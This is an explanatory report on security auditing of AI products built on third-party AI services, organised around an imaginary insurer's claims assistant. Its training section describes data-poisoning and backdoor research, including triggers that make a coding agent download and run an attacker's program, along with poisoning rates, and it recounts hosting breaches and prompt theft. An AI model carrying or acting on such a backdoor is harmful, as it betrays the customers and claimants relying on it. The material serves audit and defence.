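# Auditing AI products built on third-party AI services

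## What does the customer of an AI service control?

Many organisations build software on artificial intelligence (AI) that another company makes, runs and sells access to. Their software sends text or images over a network to a model on the other company's computers and receives the model's answer. This arrangement is called AI as a service (AIaaS). The provider is the company that trains, configures or runs the service. The customer is the organisation that builds its own product on the service, and that product is the downstream tool.

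An auditor who checks the security of a downstream tool can usually inspect the customer's code, contracts and logs. The model is harder to inspect because the provider chose its training data, trained it and decided how it runs, mostly before the customer began using it. According to *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), few products now contain an AI that their makers built from scratch, and the people who defend a product often know little or nothing about how others trained or deployed its parts.

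### Kinds of AI service

How much the customer controls depends on which type of service it buys. In *Out of Context*, Lewicki, Lee and colleagues (2023) sorted AI services into three types, ordered from the most customer control to the least.

With an automated machine learning (AutoML) platform, the customer trains its own model without writing the training code. It uploads a dataset, picks the feature to predict and sets a limit on training time, and the platform does the rest. The customer therefore knows the training data, but its control is still limited. Lewicki and colleagues ran Microsoft's platform on three public datasets and found that the model it ranked highest often treated groups less equally than available alternatives, by up to 12% on one credit dataset. Some of those alternatives were only marginally less accurate. Google's platform provided only the final model, so its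 customers had no alternatives to choose from. The experiment concerned fairness, but a customer with a security requirement would face the same limit.

An application programming interface (API) is a set of commands through which one program uses another. An AI API gives the customer use of a model that the provider has already trained. The customer has no control over the training data and little or no control over the model, but it can send any inputs it likes and study the results. Lewicki and colleagues tested four face-analysis services this way. Amazon's average error in estimating age was fairly similar across four racial groups, at seven to nine years, but it was almost 20 years for Asian faces aged 60 and over. A customer could have found that flaw through similar tests, but it could not have inspected the training images to learn the cause or retrained the model to remove it.

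A fully managed service performs a whole task, such as screening job applicants or reading X-rays. It may run several models in sequence behind an interface that the provider designs, and the customer gives up almost all control. These services are also harder to test, because providers often open them only to paying clients or through restricted demonstrations, and outsiders cannot easily access the separate models inside.

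Lewicki and colleagues left large language models out of their taxonomy, but allowed that some of their points might apply to them. An application that calls a hosted language model is closest to the API type, since the provider has trained the model and the customer sends it text. Unlike the buyer of a face-analysis service, the customer can change how the model behaves by writing instructions in plain language. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples), which makes the service more like an AutoML platform. A finished assistant with a hosted model inside is a fully managed service, so two customers using the same model can have very different amounts of control.

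### An insurer's claims assistant

EIOPA, the European Union's insurance and pensions authority, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries for its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026). Nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Customer-facing applications made up 36% of the use cases, according to *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. EIOPA (2026) also found that insurers rely heavily on outside providers, either buying finished products or building on models that others have trained.

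An imaginary insurer of homes and cars has built a claims assistant. A claimant writes that a burst pipe has ruined a kitchen floor and attaches the plumber's invoice. The insurer's software looks up the policy and adds the relevant clauses. Before the claimant's text, it also inserts a system prompt, which is a set of instructions telling the model to summarise the claim, list any missing documents, suggest a next step and promise no payment. The software sends all of this to an intermediary that sells claims software. The intermediary adds its own instructions, filters the text, picks a model and forwards the request to the provider. The provider checks the account, may add further instructions and filters, runs the model and returns the answer by the same route. A claims handler reads this draft before the claimant sees anything.

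Intermediaries such as the claims-software company are common. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025) count them among the standard roles in an AI supply chain. They note that intermediaries typically have no contact with end users, and warn that supply chains grow considerably more complex as intermediaries are added. If the insurer's only contract is with the claims-software company, any legal right to question the model provider has to pass through that company.

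All three companies can record the burst-pipe request, but they record different things. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) lists what a provider may hold: the time, network address and size of each request, its content, the response, the intermediate data from processing, and anything the provider later derives from these. Providers charge by usage, so they need some of these records just to bill customers. The insurer knows what it sent and what it received.

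### Who holds the evidence at each stage

The decisions that shape the answer to a request go back months or years. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of such a system into 32 stages, starting a new one wherever there is a material change in who could attack, what is exposed or how an attacker could reach it. Eight broader stages are enough to follow the insurer's case.

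In data collection, the provider gathers and filters text and may pay people to label it. In training, a program adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, until the model predicts that text well. Post-training then uses sample answers and human rankings of rival answers to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Batzolis and colleagues treat these two methods separately because insiders who curate the sample answers could corrupt the first, while those who rank answers or train the scoring model could corrupt the second. Evaluation tests what the model can do and how well it resists attack.

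Configuration covers every setting that affects how the trained model behaves in use, including system prompts, filters, numerical precision, the choice of version and the routing of requests between models. Serving means running the model for many customers at once. Integration means connecting the model to the customer's software, documents and permissions, and monitoring means observing the resulting system in operation.

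The table summarizes these stages as they apply to the insurer. "Directly" means the auditor can inspect the system or the original record without relying on another company's description of it.

| Stage | Who controls it | Evidence it produces | Who holds the evidence | Can the insurer's auditor examine it directly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Provider and its data suppliers | Source lists, origin records, filtering rules, labelling instructions | Provider and its data suppliers | No |
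| Training | Provider | Training code, logs, saved copies of the weights | Provider | No |
| Post-training | Provider; the customer shares control if it fine-tunes | Sample answers, preference rankings, scoring models | Provider | No, apart from any fine-tuning data of the insurer's own |
| Evaluation | Provider for the model; insurer for the assistant | Test sets, results, reports of simulated attacks | Each company holds its own; the provider may publish a selection | Partly: the insurer's own tests |
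| Configuration | Provider, intermediary and insurer, each for its own layer | System prompts, filter rules, version and routing records | Each company holds its own | Partly: the insurer's own settings |
| Serving | Provider, often on a cloud company's machines | Deployment records, staff access logs, request records | Provider and cloud company | No; the auditor can only send requests and read answers |
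| Integration | Insurer and intermediary | Source code, permissions, retrieved documents, test reports | Insurer and intermediary | Yes for the insurer's part; the intermediary must agree to open its own |
| Monitoring | All three companies, each for its own systems | Request and response logs, alerts, incident reports | Each company holds its own | Partly: the insurer's own logs |

The auditor sees the most of the integration stage and almost nothing of the earlier stages that gave the model its abilities and tendencies. Even the provider's records may be incomplete, since its model can be built from another company's model or data without the insurer knowing.

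Batzolis and colleagues argue that official rules do little to correct this imbalance. They sorted 33 provisions from the EU's AI Act, an American risk framework and an international management standard by the stage to which each applies. Ten of the 11 provisions on data and model development guide decisions, while all 22 on release and use call for evidence, such as documentation, logs or incident reports. This pattern leaves the company that deploys a system accountable for choices it typically cannot see. The researchers concede that another analyst might place some provisions differently, but they expect the main pattern to hold.

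Some of the missing evidence is sensitive. Test results reveal a model's weak spots, and Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that an attacker could use them as a guide. They advise customers to write down and justify their security assumptions about each third-party component, even a completely closed one. The insurer's file might then include the assumption that only authorised staff at the provider can alter the model, with the reasons for believing it.

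A contract can turn some of those assumptions into obligations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends terms that bar the provider from training on customer data, let the customer audit compliance, and include warranties about the origin of training data, approval of subcontractors and adequate logging. It also recommends that the customer keep a due-diligence file and update it whenever the model version changes. Such terms give the insurer grounds for a claim if the provider breaches them, but they do not let its auditor see whether the provider has complied.

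### What a security audit consists of

A security audit uses evidence to check systematically, against stated criteria, how well a system withstands attack, tampering and leakage. One criterion might be the insurer's requirement that no claimant can obtain another claimant's data through the assistant. The evidence might be the code that fetches claim files, the database permissions, a month of logs and the results of attempted attacks. A finding is the result of comparing the evidence with a criterion. For example, the auditor might find that the assistant can open any file in the database although it needs only the current claimant's. The opinion is the auditor's overall conclusion from the findings, and the scope sets out which systems, versions and dates that conclusion covers.

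The provider's closed stages limit the scope of what an auditor can conclude. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws a conclusion about the whole system from one component. An auditor who approves the insurer's code and then declares the assistant secure makes this error. The paper also recommends that findings state their assumptions and lapse when those no longer hold. On that principle, a finding that the assistant resists a certain attack would name the model version and expire when the provider replaces it.

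Brundage and colleagues propose that independent experts audit the leading AI developers themselves, with "deep, secure access to non-public information". The insurer's auditor, by contrast, examines a downstream tool and normally has only a customer's access to the provider.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines the usual terms for an auditor's access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, which is enough for standard test sets and many kinds of attack. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access opens the model's weights and internal computations, so the auditor can calculate which change to an input would most alter the output, study the mechanism behind a behaviour, or fine-tune the model to search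 for dormant abilities. Outside-the-box access covers material about the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and internal test results. It lets an auditor trace a problem to a decision the developers made, which the weights alone would not show.

The insurer's auditor can read all of the insurer's own code but has, at best, black-box access to the model. Even that access is indirect, because every test request passes through the intermediary's instructions and filters before it reaches the provider's. Casper and colleagues note that black-box access does not let an auditor study filters separately from the rest of a system. If the assistant refuses a malicious request, the auditor cannot tell whether the model refused it or a filter blocked it before it reached the model. The difference matters because the intermediary could remove its filter next month, and any protection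 that depended on it would be lost.

Outside-the-box access comes in degrees. The insurer can read whatever the provider publishes, which may include a model card, a short description of a model's intended use and test results. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for dividing accountability among the companies behind a language-model application, lists model cards, evaluation reports and risk disclosures as the documents a provider uses to account for its part. The provider writes its own model card, so an auditor who uses it relies on the provider's account of the evidence. How much access an audit needs is still disputed, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) treats access as something to measure, along with the data and computing power available to the auditor.

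### How common and how concentrated the dependence is

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent attempt to trace who depends on whom. They searched the web for news, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract every relationship the documents described. Removing duplicates and rarely mentioned names left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. They checked a random sample of 50 extracted relationships by hand. Of these, 45 matched the source in every respect, one had a wrong status, and they could not check the sources for the other four.

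The map contains chains similar to the insurer's. In one entry, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, accesses OpenAI's models through a Microsoft licence. In another, IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one, so IBM is both a customer and a provider.

Relationships between AI companies are concentrated in a small group. Google has the most links in which one organisation supplies another with goods, services or access (426), followed by Microsoft (331), OpenAI (311), the chip designer NVIDIA (275) and Anthropic (236). Among the 1,204 companies with established ties concerning AI models, the best-connected 10% hold about 85% of relationships.

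The map is good evidence that many organisations depend on a few suppliers, but it doesn't reliably show any supplier's market share. Cen and colleagues began their search from a list of 36 model providers that included all five of those leaders, so their method finds more links for those companies than for others. They counted relationships, not revenue, which they think probably understates concentration. The map also misses private contracts, such as an ordinary insurer's agreement with a software supplier, which would rarely make the news.

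The paper reports that concentration is growing, but its evidence is mixed. The share of links held by the top tenth has drifted upwards since 2023. However, the number of equally sized companies that would produce the same degree of concentration has also risen, which suggests a more even spread.

The cost of leaving a supplier may matter more to a single customer than the number of suppliers. Hopkins and colleagues observe that an application built around one model's peculiarities can be expensive to move to another. They add that large enterprise customers can have notable influence over model providers. An insurer that buys through an intermediary has less influence, since the provider may not know that it exists.

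## What can go wrong in training and configuration without the customer seeing it?

Any stage the insurer's auditor cannot inspect may fail while the claims assistant still handles most claims correctly. The evidence for such failures is uneven. Researchers have planted hidden behaviour in models they trained themselves, and have broken into hosting services through their own accounts. Thieves have taken customers' text from working AI services, and one provider's mistake put some customers' text into other customers' answers. The insurer examples below are possibilities inferred from these cases.

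### Poisoned training data

A language model learns first from an enormous collection of mostly public text, a stage called pretraining. Anyone can publish on the web, so an attacker can plant harmful examples in this collection (data poisoning) without breaking into the provider's systems. The usual aim is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a backdoor might make the assistant recommend approval whenever an invoice contains a certain phrase. The claims handler would see an ordinary recommendation, and the insurer's tests would pass unless they happened to include the phrase.

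*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption, made in earlier studies, that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text. If that were true, larger models would be safer, because they are trained on more text and the attacker would have to plant more of it. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and used proportionally more text for the larger ones. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger and normal text otherwise.

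The measure of success was perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents worked on both. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

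Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. If the insurer fine-tuned its model on old claims, a few doctored files could affect the model even if the set were very large. But its auditor could at least examine the set.

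Souly and colleagues acknowledge limits to their pretraining result. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and one more useful to an attacker might need more poisoned data. They also did not test whether the backdoors would survive post-training. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

Two papers from 2026 tested whether backdoors survive later training and got different results. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining text of three models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They then used clean data to train each model as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's program. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned and the trigger was something the victim's own files might contain, the largest agent ran the program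 on 92.7% of test requests, the middle one on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on them, and a clean one scored 58.3%.

Those rates count a request as a success if the agent obeyed at least once in 32 attempts. With a trigger that the attacker had to insert, the largest agent's rate was only 10.5%. It fell to 1.4% in a single training run with just 2,500 poisoned documents.

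Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean instruction training, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% remained in one with 709 million. The effect therefore weakened as models grew, whereas Hu and colleagues found that it strengthened. The two teams planted different behaviours, measured them differently, and used models far smaller than leading commercial ones, so neither result is enough to predict what would happen in the insurer's model.

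Graf and colleagues also estimated how much planted text would reach a training set through comments on public web pages. They sampled 181,857 pages and simulated the comments, to avoid harming real sites. About 3.4% of pages had comment sections, 71.9% of the simulated comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

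0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. The main experiments by Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 poisoned documents, and placing that many the same way would take nearly 400 million attempts. The attack that would harm a customer most is therefore much harder to mount than the gibberish experiment suggests.

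An attacker with access to the provider's post-training data would need far fewer examples. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment with 24,500 training examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those refusals (2%) made the attack succeed on more than 90% of prompts with the trigger and almost none without it. Providers usually keep such data private, so the most likely attacker is an insider or a contractor who writes examples.

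A list of the pretraining text's sources and the rules for filtering it might expose poisoning, as might a history of who wrote or changed each post-training example. The insurer has neither. Even the provider might miss poison in its own data. Hu and colleagues wrote their most effective poison as ordinary technical prose, which leaves filters little to detect.

### Sabotage by the trainer

The idea that a customer's own tests can pass a sabotaged model is older than today's language models. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, imagined a customer that designs a neural network and pays another company to train it. The customer holds back a set of labelled examples, D, that the trainer never sees. When the trained weights, Θ, arrive, it measures the model's accuracy, A, on those examples and accepts the model only if

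A(Θ, D) ≥ a*

where a* is the lowest accuracy it will tolerate. A malicious trainer can satisfy this condition and still deliver a backdoor. The examples in D do not contain the trigger, so the backdoor has no effect on the score.

Gu and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that recognised American traffic signs. It misread a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign carried a particular sticker, yet its accuracy on normal images fell by less than 1%. They then retrained the model to recognise Swedish signs, as a customer might adapt a downloaded model. It still performed 25% worse on average when the sticker was present.

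Unlike the insurer, the customer in this scenario chose the model's design and training data and received the finished weights, which stayed the same until the customer changed them. The insurer receives only answers, from a model that the provider can replace without notice. The Swedish experiment suggests that a backdoor in that model could survive fine-tuning by the insurer.

Even if the provider is honest, an intruder or a single employee with access to the training system might be able to sabotage the model. The provider's training logs and saved copies of the weights could help an investigator find when the model changed, but someone who can alter the training might also be able to alter those records.

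### Models that shape other models

Even an honest provider may not know everything that shaped its model. Developers now use existing models to write training examples, filter web pages, convert scanned documents into text and grade a new model's answers. Those models may have depended on earlier models in the same way.

*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) introduces ModSleuth, a system that traces these dependencies. ModSleuth uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read a model's official papers, web pages, dataset descriptions and code. It lists the models and datasets mentioned in those sources and works out which names refer to the same thing, because a paper may name only a family of models where the code names an exact version. It then records each dependency with a supporting passage and repeats the process for every model and dataset it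 finds.

The researchers used ModSleuth to trace four releases with extensive public documentation: Olmo 3 and DR Tulu from the Allen Institute for AI, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. ModSleuth found 1,060 dependencies that another AI model confirmed by checking the cited evidence. The best of four general-purpose AI systems tested for comparison found 314. The complete map contains 2,526 models and datasets with 9,112 links between them, and some chains are eight steps long.

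Most of this influence comes through data. Of the 1,654 confirmed links leading to the four releases, 350 concern operations such as generating or filtering training data, while only 28 concern weights taken from an earlier model. An auditor who asked a provider only which model it had started from would miss nearly all the other models involved. For each release, at least three-quarters of the links lead outside the developer's organisation.

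DR Tulu shows how such a link can go unnoticed. Its main paper attributes the training data to OpenAI's models, but an appendix mentions data from a tool called ScholarQA, whose code uses Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet by default. Adhikesaven and colleagues followed up with developers and found that some had not known about dependencies in their own models.

They also found that NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super on data derived from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, and then reported the model's score on the same test. This doesn't necessarily mean the model had seen the answers. But a customer comparing providers by their published scores would want to know, and would have to read several documents together to find out.

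These findings concern documentation, licences and the independence of tests, not attacks, although the researchers also list the risk that unexpected behaviour could pass from one model to another through training data. The counts are a lower bound because ModSleuth finds only what developers have disclosed somewhere. Nobody has a complete list to compare them with. The researchers spent many hours trying to compile one by hand for a single model and failed.

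If the insurer's model had inherited a fault this way, the insurer would see the bad answers but have no reason to suspect a model it had never heard of. To trace the fault, it would need a list of every model that generated, filtered or graded the training data, with version numbers. If a provider publishes little about its training, a system like ModSleuth has almost no material to analyze.

### Instructions added by several companies

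The provider, the intermediary and the insurer may each add a system prompt before the model reads the claim about the burst pipe. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar et al., 2025) describes an order of priority in which the provider's instructions outrank those of the company deploying the model, and both outrank the user's. Each company typically sees only its own prompt. Asking the model to reveal the others is unreliable, because some providers tell it to refuse. Microsoft's suggested prompt for customers of its Azure OpenAI service has the model reply that its rules are "confidential and permanent".

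Neumann and colleagues tested whether moving a fact from one of these layers to another changes a model's answers. They used six commercial models, one larger and one smaller from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They described the user in one of 50 ways, drawing on categories that EU data protection law protects, such as religion, health and trade union membership. The description appeared in either the system prompt or the user's message, and a control left it out.

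In the first experiment, each model described all 50 groups to every kind of user, and a separate program scored each description for negative sentiment. The researchers defined bias towards a group as the gap between its highest and lowest scores across users:

B(j) = max s(i, j) − min s(i, j)

Here s(i, j) is the negativity of the description of group j written for user i, and the maximum and minimum are taken over all users. In five of the six models, average bias (the mean of B over the groups) was higher when the system prompt identified the user. The difference was largest in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.335, and practically zero in GPT-4o mini. Of each company's two models, the larger showed the bigger difference.

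The second experiment was closer to the insurer's work. The models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, including organ transplants, disaster response and financial services. The researchers compared the rankings with those from the control version using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. Naming the user's group in the system prompt changed the rankings more than naming it in the user's message, except in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the prompts only hinted at the group through tastes and habits, the larger models' rankings changed more if the hints were in the user's message.

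These results show that position can matter, but not how much it matters in a current product. Newer models have replaced the six tested, and the program that scored sentiment may itself be biased. The researchers also could not see the providers' own system prompts, so they could not separate the effects of those prompts from the effects of the text they added.

The claims-software company might copy a line from the policy file into its system prompt, such as a note that the claimant is disabled. The assistant might then suggest different next steps for two nearly identical claims, and the insurer could not tell why. A rule further up could also weaken the insurer's security instruction not to promise payment. An auditor could settle such a case with the complete text that the model received, if each part were labeled with its author. The provider's computers process that text, but the provider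 may not store it or know which customer wrote which part. Neumann and colleagues argue that audits should cover system prompts as well as training data and outputs.

### Shared machines

Some configuration errors expose a customer's data without changing how the model behaves for that customer. In 2026 the internet company Cloudflare set up the language model GLM-5.3 to accept prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, or word fragments, although the memory for processing them had room for only 681,280. Cloudflare knew about the mismatch before launch but assumed that its serving software, SGLang, would reject anything too long. The memory kept data from earlier requests until new data replaced it. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's report, 155 answers to very long prompts between 27 August and 9 September contained text from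 other customers' requests. An outside researcher reported the leak, and Cloudflare fixed its service on 9 September.

This was an accident, and the customers whose text leaked had no obvious way to notice it. If the insurer had been one of them, its logs would have shown a normal request and a normal answer, while the claimant's details appeared in an answer to a stranger. The memory settings and the untested assumption about SGLang would have revealed the danger, but both were internal to Cloudflare.

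Customers can also deliberately break through the barriers between accounts. In 2024 the security company Wiz found two flaws that made this possible at Hugging Face, which stores and runs models for its users. Wiz's researchers exploited the first by uploading a model containing malicious code, which gave them access that could have reached other customers' private models. The second would have let them overwrite other customers' applications in a shared store. The two companies mitigated the flaws together, and Hugging Face began using Wiz's products to scan continuously for vulnerabilities and unsafe cloud settings. TechTarget reported that in June of that year Hugging Face also detected suspicious activity on its application-hosting service and had to reset keys and tokens.

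Wiz found a related flaw at Replicate, another company that runs models for customers. In a test described in *The risk in malicious AI models*, Wiz's researchers intercepted a request from a second account of their own, read the model's answer and showed that they could change it. An attacker could have done the same to other customers. For the insurer, that might mean a stranger reading a claim or changing the suggested next step before the answer came back.

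Replicate staff members nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke gave their own explanation in *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*. Customers' models shared a network with a trusted control program whose internal traffic was unencrypted. Replicate had known it needed to encrypt this traffic, but thought the separation between programs gave it more time. On 2 February 2024 it removed the network privileges the attack relied on, and by 20 February it had encrypted all internal traffic from the models. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

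*Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes another way to escape the containers that separate customers' programs, this time through a flaw in a component made by NVIDIA. The flaw affected Replicate and the cloud company DigitalOcean. NVIDIA has since fixed it, but the researchers advise hosting companies not to rely on containers as their only barrier.

Criminals have since stolen customers' prompts from the working services of three companies that host AI models, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many such hosts, dropped all three. It also stopped listing 125 of its connections as eligible for a promise to keep no data.

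*Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the security researcher HD Moore exposed the thefts. Between July and November 2026, his team sent about two million prompts, each containing a unique fake secret such as a password or web address. Each secret went to only one provider, and Moore controlled the systems where anyone would try to use it, so any attempt to use a secret identified the service that had leaked it. The study also found resellers logging prompts and services ignoring privacy settings.

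The three hosts did not know about the breaches, so if the insurer had asked them directly, they could have answered honestly and still been wrong. The intermediary's routing records would show whether any of the insurer's claims had gone to those hosts, if the intermediary had kept the records and agreed to share them.

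## What have auditors found when a supplier held the system?

The most detailed published audits of supplier-run AI cover Dutch government algorithms and a drug company's AI projects. They predate products like the insurer's claims assistant, but they show where the auditors got stuck and often why. Some suppliers refused to share information, some customers had never negotiated for it, and others had not looked at what they already held. More openness from suppliers helps only with the first problem. The second requires better contracts, and the third requires better management by the customer.

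### Missing agreements

For *Understanding algorithms*, published in January 2021, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked every Dutch ministry which algorithms it used to make predictions or decisions. It also interviewed officials and studied documents. Most of the algorithms were fairly simple, and nearly every ministry said it had no complete list of its algorithms.

The auditors then examined three systems in depth: a decision tree that recommended which citizens' applications needed extra checks, a system that detected unusual objects for inspectors, and a facial recognition system that let people into a building or site. The audit covered governance, the model and its data, privacy, ethics and IT general controls. The part closest to a security audit was the IT general controls, which are the ordinary protections around a computer system, such as limits on who can use it, rules for changing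 it, and backups.

One ministry ran its algorithm itself and could supply documents on every subject. An outside company managed the second algorithm, and a shared government IT organisation managed the third. For these two, the auditors could not establish whether many of the required IT controls existed. Officials assumed that the organisation in charge had proper controls, but could not provide proof, or not at short notice, when the auditors asked for it. Irrgang (2021), in *Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit*, later told a conference that algorithms from external suppliers are harder to monitor and control.

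The officials lacked evidence about how others managed the systems, and the Netherlands Court of Audit recommended that they ask for it, for example through reports by IT auditors. Commercial secrecy does not explain these gaps well, since one of the two managers was a public body. The Court also concluded that the algorithms "were not black boxes", because its auditors had been able to analyse them.

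To comply with privacy law, one system did not store the data it had processed, so the auditors could not check that data afterwards. The insurer could face the same trade-off. If the model provider promises to delete every request, claimants' details are safer, but an auditor has less to examine when something goes wrong.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's next audit, *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), tested nine algorithms in use at nine organisations. The full Dutch version, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), sets out the method. The auditors chose algorithms that could affect many people or seemed likely to cause trouble, so the results do not represent the whole government. They rated each safeguard using documents, interviews and what they observed during the interviews, then let the organisation respond. An algorithm failed if a high risk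 remained on any important point; three passed and six failed.

Two of the organisations that failed had outsourced both the development and management of their algorithm without agreeing who was responsible for what. One was the National Office for Identity Data, which used a supplier's image-recognition software to check the quality of passport photos. According to Algemene Rekenkamer, the software had become a black box because the contract contained no clear agreements about it. The office could not check whether the software still worked properly. Neither the office nor the auditors knew which features of a photo it used, so they could not tell whether it rejected photos of people of some nationalities more often than others.

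The office soon said it had set requirements for the supplier and was checking them, according to Ministerie van BZK's *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (2022), the interior ministry's reply to the audit. A new procedure also barred the supplier from changing the algorithm without the office's knowledge. By October the government could tell parliament that the software checked whether the head was the right size and centred, and whether the eyes were level (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2022). The system also kept a record of which version had assessed each photo. This is the government's own account, but the speed of the changes suggests that the supplier would have accepted such terms earlier if the office had insisted.

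The other organisation was the justice ministry's migration department. It used a search tool that could find a foreign national's existing records even without an exact match. The Dutch police's IT service ran the tool, so trade secrets are an unlikely explanation here too. The ministry accepted that it was still responsible for the risks after outsourcing, but questioned why the auditors had rated such a simple search tool as high-risk.

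The four other failures had little to do with suppliers. The police, for example, had not checked their own crime-forecasting system for bias. Six of the nine organisations did not know whether access to their algorithm and its data was limited to the staff who needed it. The agency that sends out traffic fines passed even though it depended on another public body for vehicle owners' details. It had a written agreement on the quality of that service and regularly monitored performance and disruptions.

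The insurer could ask for similar terms, such as advance notice of model changes and a version number with every answer. But it would have to negotiate them through the claims-software company, and it would probably have less bargaining power than a government office that commissions its own software.

### Training data held by vendors

AstraZeneca, a drug company with more than 76,000 employees, had its AI work audited in the last quarter of 2021. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) is based on 12 months of observing the company as it prepared for and underwent the audit. The researchers joined weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, and the researchers acknowledge that such a tie can create pressure to report favourable results.

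An outside firm audited ethics and process at AstraZeneca but ran no technical tests. It compared the company's practices with the company's published principles, one of which was that its AI should be private and secure. The auditors reviewed how AstraZeneca governed AI in general and looked more closely at selected projects. They relied on interviews and sample documents, and did not examine source code, datasets or model outputs in detail. The audit still took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work.

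AstraZeneca's rules call for robust and inclusive datasets, so the auditors asked how project teams had collected, cleaned and processed their training data. This worked for systems the company had trained itself, but for systems bought from vendors, neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could fully see the training data or the vendor's internal processes. When the auditors asked about one system's data, a participant replied, "I have tried to get access to the same data but without success", and referred them to the external partner.

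Unlike the Dutch officials, AstraZeneca had asked for the information and not received it. Mökander and Floridi do not report the partner's reasons or the terms of the contract. The partner may have been protecting a trade secret or patients' privacy, or AstraZeneca may have had no right to the data. The researchers recommend adding ethical criteria to the company's existing procurement process and holding purchased systems to the same requirements as in-house ones. They warn that a company might otherwise outsource its most sensitive projects to partners not bound by its rules.

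Another of the audit's limits came from AstraZeneca itself, which had no complete inventory of its AI systems. The auditors therefore depended on the business to identify the projects they would examine. An organisation could use that arrangement to steer auditors away from its weakest work, although the researchers do not suggest that AstraZeneca did so.

A security auditor would have needed more than answers to these questions, because even an honest vendor may not know that someone has poisoned its data.

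### Models that change during a test

Specialists who test leading AI models often have little more access than an ordinary customer. In an appendix on current practice, Brundage and colleagues report that many evaluators use a public API or get brief access before a model's release, rarely more than a few weeks ahead. They seldom if ever receive training data, model internals or even basic documents about how the developer trained the model.

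A few evaluators have had more access. American and British government institutes have tested models before release, and the non-profit organisations METR and Apollo Research have run pilot projects with developers. As far as the researchers know, the extra access was limited to some unpublished documents, the model's written reasoning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, private assurances from the company and one staff interview. They place the best current practice at the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance.

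Evaluators also struggle to make sure the system they are testing stays the same. A provider may introduce a new reasoning setting without warning, which breaks an assumption built into the test, or update the model partway through, which invalidates earlier results. When its computers are overloaded, it may switch to a weaker model or a quantized one, which stores its weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and computing power. Evaluators have limited ability to confirm that such a change has happened. They also face more mundane obstacles, such as strict limits on the number of requests, bugs that appear only after hours of testing, and large models that respond so slowly that the connection fails.

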